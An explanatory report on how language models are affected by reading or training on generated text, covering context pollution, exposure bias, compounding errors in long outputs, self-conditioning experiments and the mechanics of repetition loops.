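# Language models that feed on their own output: the artifacts that result and how to contain them

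## How language models come to read their own output

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, as do agents that write software. The first such models learned almost entirely from human writing. Current models also process text that they or other models wrote, both in the conversations they continue and in their training data. This text can affect what a model writes next. The model may repeat a sentence without end, build on an earlier wrong figure, pick up a turn of phrase from another model, or gradually lose rare words and facts. Researchers mostly study these effects separately, and they disagree about how serious some of them are.

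### Predicting and generating text

Language models predict tokens, which *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) defines as discrete units of text, typically words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

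A language model normally reads its own output as it generates text. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The text that the model reads at each step is called its context. At first the context holds only the instructions and the user's question, but from the second token on it also holds what Jurafsky and Martin call the model's "own subsequently generated outputs". When a model has written a hundred tokens in answer to a ten-token question, about nine tenths of its context is its own output.

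The program can pick tokens in several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks unlikely tokens, by dividing every score by a number τ before the softmax. At τ = 1 the probability of "all" stays at 0.44. At 0.5 it rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10 the four words are nearly equally likely. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy decoding produces generic and often repetitive text. Under plain sampling, thousands of odd tokens are each improbable but together get picked often enough to produce strange sentences.

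One more quantity recurs in almost every experiment on this subject. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text:

$$\text{perplexity} = P(w_1, \dots, w_n)^{-1/n}$$

$P$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole text of $n$ tokens. If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, $P$ is their product, 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. A lower perplexity means that the model predicts the text better. A false sentence in familiar words can have a very low perplexity, because perplexity does not measure truth.

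### How training works

Training sets the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its predictions. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, developers run the network over enormous corpora, mostly web text together with books, code and reference works. They adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The procedure does not distinguish true sentences from false ones, or human writing from machine output.

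During pretraining, the model always continues the real text. If it predicts "the" where the corpus has "all", its next prediction still follows "all". This is called teacher forcing. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) contrast it with ordinary use, where the model has only its own earlier predictions to continue from. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a model in pretraining is therefore never exposed to the consequences of its own outputs.

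Pretraining produces a base model, which is fluent but not yet much use as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. People write some of these responses and, as van Duijn and colleagues describe, larger models write others to fill gaps. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the weights shift towards answers that rate well. The rating may come from a second model that approximates human preferences, or from a mechanical check such as whether a program passes its tests. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as optimizing the model over "its own outputs".

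Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, also uses generated text. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an off-policy form, in which the student learns to predict text the teacher writes, and an on-policy form, in which the student writes the samples itself. Developers deliberately use generated text in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. It also enters pretraining by accident, because web crawlers collect whatever people publish, including text that models wrote for them. Google researchers warned of this in 2011, when machine translations had begun to appear in the training data for translation systems.

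### Two routes back to the model

Generated text can affect a model within seconds through its context, without changing its weights. It can also affect models through training data, which changes the weights and takes as long as building the next model. Ott calls the deterioration of a model's context over a long generation "context collapse" and compares it with "model collapse", the established name for degradation through training on generated data. Authors define model collapse in incompatible ways.

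Suppose a user asks a chat model for a short history of Tarnwick, a fictional town whose bridge opened in 1849 and was destroyed by a flood in 1900. When the model reaches the year the bridge opened, it gives 1849 a probability of 0.8 and 1894 a probability of 0.2 (treating a year as one token). It samples 1894, so the reply now contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1894."

From then on that sentence is part of the context. When the reply reaches the flood, the model will probably say that the bridge was only six years old, although it had stood for fifty-one, because it correctly calculates the age from the wrong construction year. If the user then asks for a timeline, the chat program normally sends the whole transcript, including the model's earlier replies, back to the model. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) question this default in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* and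 use the term "context pollution" for errors, inventions and stylistic habits that carry over from earlier replies. If the user instead asks the original question in a fresh conversation, the probability of 1894 is again 0.2.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured how much one earlier token affects a model's later answer, using 22 open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Armstrong placed a one-word answer, Yes or No, in the model's own previous turn and then asked a different question about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?". The two versions of each conversation differed only in that token, and neither asked the model to be consistent. Across 3,600 such pairs, the first answer shifted the odds of the second, sometimes towards the same word and sometimes away from it. Most of the effect depended on one pattern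 of internal activity. When Armstrong erased that pattern, at most 17% of the shift remained in any model. The questions asked for survey-style judgments rather than facts, so the experiment shows that a model's earlier words influence later ones but does not show how often they lead it to say something false.

Now suppose that the user puts the history on the town's website. A crawler collects the page, and a developer includes it in the pretraining data for a new model. Teacher forcing treats 1894 as the correct next token, so training raises its probability. Suppose also that ten human-written pages give the correct date, and that forty users publish histories written by the first model. At an error rate of 0.2, about eight of those forty pages contain the false year. A new model that matched the frequencies in its data would then write 1894 with probability 8/50, or 0.16. That probability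 would be zero if the model had trained only on the human-written pages, and 0.2 if it had trained only on the generated ones. Real models do not match page frequencies this exactly, but the generated pages still make the false year more likely. The new model can give that year to someone who has never used the old one, and taking down the website after training does not correct it.

The routes also feed into each other. If a model with a search tool fetches the Tarnwick page while answering a question, the false date enters its context without any training. Someone may then post the model's answer online.

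### Whose text counts as the model's own

In the strict sense, a model's own text is text that the same weights produced. A looser sense includes text by an earlier version of the model, and a still looser one includes text by a different model with similar training data. Experimenters do not always keep to one sense. In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues left the logged replies from real chats in the conversation history, regardless of which model wrote them, and had four other models continue the conversations. They ran a separate check with each model's own replies.

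Some evidence suggests that the substitution matters. Asvin G. and Lindsey had each of five chat models read its own answers to 20 prompts and the other four models' answers to the same prompts. They measured entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates its probability on fewer next tokens. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. The gap was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy here) at about 70 billion; in base models it was essentially absent. Larger chat models therefore continue their own text with more confidence than they continue text from other models. This greater confidence does not by itself show that mistakes carry over more easily from a model's own text.

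In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on text that different models had generated without any prompt. The model's own text helped most, followed by text from a larger model of the same series. Text from Qwen3-8B, which is larger and more capable but was trained with a different recipe, helped less. Text from LLaMA-3.2-1B, a model of another family, helped least and often did damage.

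*BeyondWeb* (2025), by contrast, found similar gains whichever model family produced the synthetic text. Models from four families rephrased web pages, and the researchers trained a new model on each set of rephrasings mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. Accuracy rose by 3.4 to 4.4 percentage points over a baseline of 45.5%. The two findings are probably compatible. A rephraser starts from a page that already has content, while a model writing without a source text can supply only what its weights hold, so the choice of model plausibly matters more in the second case.

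Different models can also produce such similar text that a model reading another's output is, in a loose sense, reading its own. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Across open-ended questions, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that on one leaderboard dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A rival company's model may therefore be prone to the same false date for Tarnwick, so asking it to check the first model's work is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

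### Artifacts, errors and containment

In this report, an artifact is a flaw or habit in a model's text that comes from reading or learning from generated text, and not from the human text the model was meant to imitate. The first "1894" was an ordinary error, because the model had no generated sentence about the bridge to draw on. It had learned the date imperfectly and sampled the wrong year. The six-year-old bridge is an artifact, and so is the false year in the second model. A pet phrase that a student model picks up from its teacher is also an artifact, even though it isn't false.

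The way to tell them apart is to remove the generated text and see whether the flaw disappears. This is easy when the text is in the model's context. Huang and colleagues describe a real case in which a user asked for code to plot data with one method, UMAP, and later with another, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from its earlier reply, the Jaccard metric, which caused a bug in the new code. The new code was correct once that reply was removed from the context. When the text is in the training data, the test requires training a second model without the suspect text, which is expensive, and outsiders can't do it if a company keeps its data private. Jiang and colleagues therefore offer contamination by generated text only as a possible explanation for the similarity between models, alongside shared data sources.

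Containment is any measure that keeps the effects of generated text from spreading to the rest of a model's behaviour. In the Tarnwick case, someone could delete the faulty reply before asking the next question, check the date before the page enters a training set, or keep the ten human pages in that set.

Training on generated text often works, so excluding it altogether would be a poor remedy. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) samples programs from a model and fine-tunes the same model on them without checking them. This raised the share of problems that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved at the first attempt on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, from 42.4% to 55.3%. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) trains a model only on answers that pass the model's own checks. It reports gains with the checks in place, but also that unfiltered answers can hurt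 performance and that the method can reinforce systematic mistakes.

Whether training on its own output harms a model depends partly on the model. Alemohammad and colleagues got broad gains in reasoning, mathematics and code from Qwen2.5-0.5B, though one of the gains in mathematics spiked early and then faded. The same procedure did not improve LLaMA-3.2-1B's mathematics and made its code substantially worse. How long the training lasts and whether the older data is kept probably matter too. Alemohammad and colleagues trained briefly and gently on top of a finished model, and they note that reports of collapse mainly concern many rounds of training, or new text that replaces the old.

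## Why one mistake makes the next more likely

In the Tarnwick example, the wrong opening year led the model to give the wrong age for the bridge. Errors can also lead to later ones less directly. A model may predict badly because a flawed context no longer resembles its training text, or because a transcript full of errors makes another error the likely continuation. Older research calls this exposure bias. Since 2025, several groups have studied self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to err more often when its context contains its own earlier errors.

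### Exposure bias

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training by teacher forcing, where a model continues correct text, and use, where it continues its own. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) explains that the contexts a model builds in use do not resemble the ones it learned from, because they contain its own errors. Human writing contains mistakes too, but they are mistakes made by people, followed by what people write after them.

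In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) made this worry precise with tools from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver rarely leaves the middle of the lane, so if the program drifts to the edge of the road, it has almost no examples of how to steer back.

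For text, the context is like the position on the road, and the next token is like the turn of the wheel. Arora and colleagues show that teacher forcing is then equivalent to behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning. Behaviour cloning trains the learner to copy the expert's move in each situation the expert met, without accounting for where the learner's own moves lead.

### How fast errors can add up

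Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the worst-case cost of behaviour cloning grows with the square of the task's length. The reasoning takes only a few lines. Let T be the number of steps and $e_t$ the chance of an error at step t when everything before it is correct, with e as the average of these chances. Assume the worst, which is that every step after the first error is also wrong. A first error at step t then costs T − t + 1 errors in all, and the chance that the first error falls there is at most $e_t$. So

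$$\text{expected errors} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; eT^2$$

If an error didn't make later errors more likely, a model with an error rate of e per step would make eT errors on average over T steps. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, that is 0.1 errors, compared with an upper bound of eT², or 10, when errors can compound.

In some tasks, one mistake leads to many more. For example, a model might have to write "left" and "right" alternately, but repeat the previous word by mistake once in a thousand times. After one slip, every word is in the wrong place until a second slip restores the order. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula for this case from earlier work by Kääriäinen. On average, it gives 4.7 misplaced words in a list of 100 and 17.7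 in a list of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. If the model were given the correct previous word every time, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Mistakes compound less if the learner gets corrections in the situations it creates itself. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra loss is then at most ueT, where e is the learner's error rate in those situations and u is the most that one wrong move can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A person who took over the left-right list after a slip could put the next word in its proper place at once, so u is 1 and errors grow only in proportion to length. In their method, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert gives the right move for each situation the learner reached, and the learner is retrained with those answers added to its training data. For a language model, that would mean having it write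 half a reply and asking a person to write what should come next.

If one mistake can ruin everything after it, u is as large as T and the quadratic growth returns. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm avoids this growth, even if it can ask an expert what to do. For text, the growth therefore depends on how often a writer can recover from a mistake. A writer can nearly always recover from a wrong date, since the next sentence can correct it.

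### Letting the model practise on its own text

In 2015, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the correct tokens in the training context with tokens that the model generated. *A Systematic Study of Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Generation* (2023) mentions that this makes the training signal inaccurate. If the original reads "opened in 1849 and stood for fifty-one years" and the model's 1894 replaces 1849, training still rewards "fifty-one", so the model learns to continue 1894 with a number that contradicts it.

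Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning in the same year. The model then continues from its own tokens during training, as it will in use, and doesn't have to reproduce an original that no longer fits. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes the intuition as teaching a model to correct its earlier mistakes instead of making more.

Arora and colleagues criticize papers proposing such remedies for reporting better text without showing that reduced exposure bias caused the improvement. This criticism seems fair. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs has since become a normal stage in training chat models, mostly for reasons other than exposure bias. Current chat models are therefore not pure behaviour clones, and results on older models may not apply to them.

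### The dispute over its importance

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) doubts that exposure bias does much harm. It argues that a model harmed by reading its own text should write noticeably better when it continues human text. The researchers trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue human passages, its own passages, human passages with the words shuffled, and random words.

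The model seemed to continue human and generated passages equally well. On BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts, continuations of human passages scored 0.998 times as high as continuations of generated ones when the passages were 20 words long, and 1.001 times as high at 60 words. The gap did not widen with length. Shuffling the passages did lower the scores, with continuations of intact passages scoring 6% better than those of shuffled ones at 20 words and 10% better at 60. Even after random words, the model soon returned to recognisable English, which Tianxing He and colleagues call self-recovery.

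The recovery was mostly grammatical. In one sample, after a string of random words, the model wrote about a politician who "had died that same day of mild cancer of the left foot". Overlap with reference texts is weak evidence that a sentence is true or sensible.

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. They gave it 20,000 openings of 50 tokens each and let it write up to 512 tokens. At each step they compared its predictions with those of a reference model, a GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia. The accumulated error grew almost as fast as the square of the length. Under greedy decoding, the model made 61% more errors than it would have without accumulation. The excess fell to 39% with sampling at temperature 1 and to 25% at temperature 1.2.

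They also found that perplexity is a poor measure of this problem. It had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on human text, but only 0.40 with the error on generated text. This makes sense, because developers compute perplexity on human text, where the model never has to continue from its own output.

The choice of decoding explains part of the disagreement. He et al. used plain sampling, which in Arora's measurements did much less damage than greedy decoding. Greedy decoding also produces repetition loops, which have separate causes. Arora's measurements may have become less reliable as the contexts became strange, because the reference model had also learned from human text. Neither team checked whether the generated text was factually accurate, but together the two studies suggest that small models recover their fluency while drifting away from what a better-informed model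 would write.

### Must long outputs fail?

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that accumulating errors mean autoregressive models, which generate each token from the text they have already written, are "doomed". If e is the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun used the word "doomed" again at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

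The same algebra also has an encouraging side, as Sinha and colleagues point out. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task that it completes with probability s has about

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For a success rate of one half, a step accuracy of 0.99 gives 69 steps and 0.999 gives 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer. Users who need 99% success get far less, about ten steps at 0.999.

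Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists its assumptions: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

A constant error rate is implausible because some tokens are much harder than others. After "the bridge opened", the word "in" is nearly certain and the year is not. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore split a text of n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and the rest:

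$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If only those 90 tokens in a text of 1,000 carried a 1% risk of error, and the others carried none, the whole text would be correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried that risk. The chance of a correct text would still fall exponentially with length, but about eleven times more slowly. To avoid exponential decay, the number of key tokens has to grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but they say that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in the formula on a single benchmark.

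A language model's errors are not independent, because one error makes the next more likely. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Suppose a model errs at 1% of steps until its first error and at 5% of steps afterward. Over 100 steps, it has a 63% chance of making at least one error, and an average of 36.6 steps follow the first error (counting zero for runs without one). The expected number of errors is therefore 0.63 + 0.05 × 36.6, or about 2.5, compared with 1 at a steady 1% rate.

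The share of runs with no errors, however, is 37% in both cases, because one error can't make others more likely until it has occurred. LeCun's formula counts only error-free runs, so this kind of dependence doesn't change its result. But the failed runs now contain 3.9 errors on average instead of 1.6, which makes them harder to repair.

How far an error spreads also depends on the kind of text. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) develops a theory in which accumulated error stays below an upper limit when tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, which Majumdar takes to be typical of code. In the theory, accumulated error cannot fall below a certain level when tokens depend on distant ones, as in free-form writing.

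LeCun's argument depends most on its weakest assumption, that models never recover. Miranda suggests assuming instead that a model moves between being on track and off track. If it leaves the track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, then in a long text it is on track about r/(e + r) of the time. If e is 1% and r is 10%, that is 91%, however long the text becomes. The left-right list is the special case in which r equals e, so in the long run half its words are misplaced. Miranda proposes testing whether this curve or LeCun's fits real systems better, but reports no results.

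Studies of whether models recover from their errors have had mixed results. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares ordinary chat models with thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often on benchmarks that reward step-by-step work, but the ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a logic benchmark. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents that choose one action at a time rarely recovered from early errors, while agents that compare whole sequences of actions before acting consistently did.

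So the formula describes a system that never checks or corrects what it has written. Even for such a system, whether a long output is "doomed" depends on how small e can get. In a test described below, GPT-5 carried out 2,176 lookups and additions in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. If it could not recover from errors, it would have needed an error rate of at most about one in 9,750 steps.

### The running-sum experiments

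Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant when a task is long but trivial. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of its common five-letter words. In every turn, the user supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers first tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, which answered without writing out any reasoning.

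All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

Self-conditioning cannot explain that early decline, because the history contains no mistakes until the model makes its first. To study what happens after that, the researchers scored each turn separately. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. If the true total is 40 but the model has said 41, and the next word is worth 7, then 48 counts as correct. One mistake therefore doesn't make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the conversation went on, so this further decline needs another explanation.

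Accuracy might have fallen because models often do worse with long contexts, whatever the contexts contain, or because the errors themselves did harm. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Since the length was the same in each case, the errors must have caused the additional loss.

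Larger models overcame only one of these problems. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free. When the history contained errors, their accuracy dropped too.

Sinha and colleagues think self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A model predicts the likely continuation of its context, and a transcript with many wrong sums is likely to continue with another. Exposure bias would be a different mechanism, in which the model performs worse simply because the context is unfamiliar. The experiment does not rule that out, since a history full of wrong sums is probably unfamiliar to the model.

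An earlier sign of the same problem came in 2023, when Muru Zhang and colleagues described how hallucinations, meaning confident false statements by a model, can snowball. A model that had given a wrong answer then produced false claims to support it, including some that it could recognise as false when asked separately. As with the Tarnwick bridge, the later claims follow from the content of the first one. The running-sum result is more surprising because a wrong total gives no reason to add the next number incorrectly.

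The researchers also read annotated records of failed agents to see whether something similar happens in realistic work. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household) resembled self-conditioning. In these cases, agents repeated an action that had already failed or misjudged their progress because of their own earlier notes. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that these classifications are subjective. Because the agents' histories were not controlled, the classifications also cannot establish that earlier errors caused later ones.

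### What helped and what did not

Thinking made the largest difference. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not have this effect.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have shifted thinking models away from continuing the context and towards getting the task right. The other possible reason is that the chat format removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. The models can do without those answers here because all the user's words are still in the context, and they can rebuild the total from them. An agent cannot do this if its own notes are the only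 record of its work.

Asking the models to verify the previous total at each turn, and recalculate it if necessary, was less successful. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checking used up their context window, the maximum length of text they can read, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly, so their errors were probably correlated.

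A sliding window that kept only the most recent turns in the context worked better, and performance improved as the window shrank. This task requires only the last total and the new word, whereas most conversations refer to things said much earlier.

### Does thinking remove the effect?

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) limit this claim in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to verify each solution before writing their own. Qwen3-32B, from the family that had seemed immune, solved 65% of the selected problems from a 2024 mathematics competition without a wrong solution to read, 41% after reading one and 30% after reading two. The strongest models declined less. GPT-5's score fell from 87.5% to 82% on one competition and did not drop on another. Each competition contributed only 10 to 21 problems, so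 the individual figures are rough, but scores also fell on science questions, code and puzzles.

Accuracy dropped on most benchmarks even when the prompt stated that the draft was incorrect. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were structurally closer to the wrong draft than solutions written without it. Some models recovered when they identified the error themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B did not. When it repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell from round to round.

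These results need not contradict Sinha's. The wrong solutions in the main test came from a pool of models, not from the model's own earlier turns, and the instructions made the model read them closely. In the running-sum task, the thinking models did not use their earlier answers. Thinking may therefore protect a model mainly when the model can start again from reliable information, and much less when it has to work with the faulty text.

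In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested models in a setting closer to an ordinary chat. They placed wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns, or had the user suggest them, and then asked for a solution. Performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding for a group of frontier models that included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures combine Gemini, which had a limited thinking budget, with the other models. In further tests on three small open models (2 to 4 billion parameters), performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

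A long context can also weaken a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that adding text to the prompt made models reason more briefly and check themselves less often. Inserting the words "Wait, let's check everything again" improved accuracy, but the improvement was larger without the added text.

Both Cheng's and Nam's teams tried to train this weakness out of models by exposing them to mistakes during training, an approach similar in spirit to DAgger. Nam and colleagues added artificial mistakes to the conversations used in reinforcement learning. Performance in faulty contexts was 43 to 60% higher than after the same training without the added mistakes. Cheng and colleagues taught GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft wrong. Its accuracy with one wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one competition, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on another. The model also became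 worse at using correct drafts.

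## Why models get stuck repeating themselves

In a repetition loop, a model writes the same words over and over, often until it reaches its length limit, whereas the models in the earlier examples kept writing new text after a mistake. GPT-2 looped in most of the passages it wrote by greedy decoding. Looping became less severe as chat models improved, but it returned with reasoning models.

### What counts as a loop

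Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define a repetition cycle of length n as a text in which, from some position T onwards, every token equals the one n places later:

$$w_t = w_{t+n} \quad \text{for all } t \ge T$$

If a model endlessly repeats "The bridge opened in 1849.", and the words, the year and the full stop are one token each, the repeated sequence is six tokens long, so n is 6.

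Real outputs are finite, so experimenters have to choose how much repetition counts as a loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive tokens (a 30-gram) appears in it at least 20 times.

The cut-off has to be strict because good writing also contains repetition. A biography keeps using its subject's name, and the decimals of 1/7 repeat the same six digits. When Pipis's team tried a looser rule of ten tokens appearing ten times, the measured looping rate of one model, QwQ-32B, rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the additional cases they checked by hand were harmless, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression. Immediate repetition of a whole sentence is a better sign of trouble because it is rare in ordinary text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break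 the Loop*, found a rate of 0.02% in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

### Why the likeliest text repeats itself

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) drew wide attention to text degeneration, their term for output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. They had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web documents, and counted a passage as stuck if it ended with the same phrase three or more times in a row. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages were stuck. The rate was 0.22% when the model sampled from its full probability distribution, and 0.28% in human text.

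The model assigned high probability to the looping text. The greedy passages had a perplexity of 1.50 under the model that wrote them, compared with 12.38 for human writing. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious and so regularly use words that are hard to predict, which is why text made only of the most predictable words doesn't resemble human writing.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, put much of the blame on the training objective. Ordinary training pays little attention to which token ranks first, and greedy decoding uses only that one. In their model, the top-ranked word had already appeared among the previous 128 words 62% of the time. For the words that people actually wrote next, the figure was 49%. Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for each unwanted token c, such as one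 already in the context:

$$-\log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

The penalty is about 0.1 when the model gives the token a probability of 0.1, and 2.3 when it gives 0.9.

Neither account explains why a loop is so hard to leave. Xu and colleagues placed copies of a sentence in a model's context and measured the probability of another copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the sentence's tokens. With further copies, the sentence's probability rose almost steadily and then levelled off, an effect they call self-reinforcement. The effect appeared even with strings of random tokens. The probability rose faster for sentences to which the model had initially assigned a high probability, and those are the sentences that greedy decoding produces.

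Sampling can break a loop, because one unexpected token ends the match with the earlier copies. Xu and colleagues think this is why Tianxing He's team saw models recover from bad contexts when using sampling. But self-reinforcement makes escape harder with every repeat. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of leaving a loop after the first copy. If the chance stays at 50%, the loop lasts two rounds on average and is certain to end. If each copy halves the chance, the probability that the loop never ends is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 and so on, or about 29%. In Xu's measurements, the probability of repeating leveled off, so a sampled loop may end eventually, but possibly not before the output limit.

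### How a network copies

Some attention heads, the parts of a network that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, specialise in copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes a circuit of two such heads in different layers. In the text "The bridge opened in 1849. The bridge", one head has attached to each token some information about the token before it, so "opened" is marked as following "bridge". At the second "bridge", the other head, called an induction head, attends to "opened" because of that mark and raises the probability of writing it again. Once "opened" is written, the same process raises the probability of "in", and so on through the sentence.

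This ability lets a model reuse an unfamiliar name or follow examples in a prompt. It can also sustain a loop, because every repeat adds another place to copy the same continuation from. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a theory that loops occur when induction heads dominate the output and suppress the contributions of other heads. The evidence for what these heads do is weaker in large models, because Olsson and colleagues established their role in small models by disabling them but had mainly correlations for large ones.

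Copying also cannot explain the first repeat. Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia, a family of open models, the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human sentences. Under greedy decoding, 82% of the continuations became repetitive. They then placed two copies of each repeated phrase in a fresh context, so that the model would produce the same loop by copying. The outputs matched, but the activity inside the network differed. When a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell into the loop by itself, its predictions were confident from the start, and many attention heads each contributed a little. Two heads that also drove copying in the prompted case became fully active only at the second repeat. Something else probably starts such a loop, and the copying heads then help sustain it.

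*Repetition Neurons* (2024) found neurons linked to repetition in the same layers as induction heads in Gemma-2B, but in Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B their layers did not align strongly. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reports that switching off certain internal features reduces repetition.

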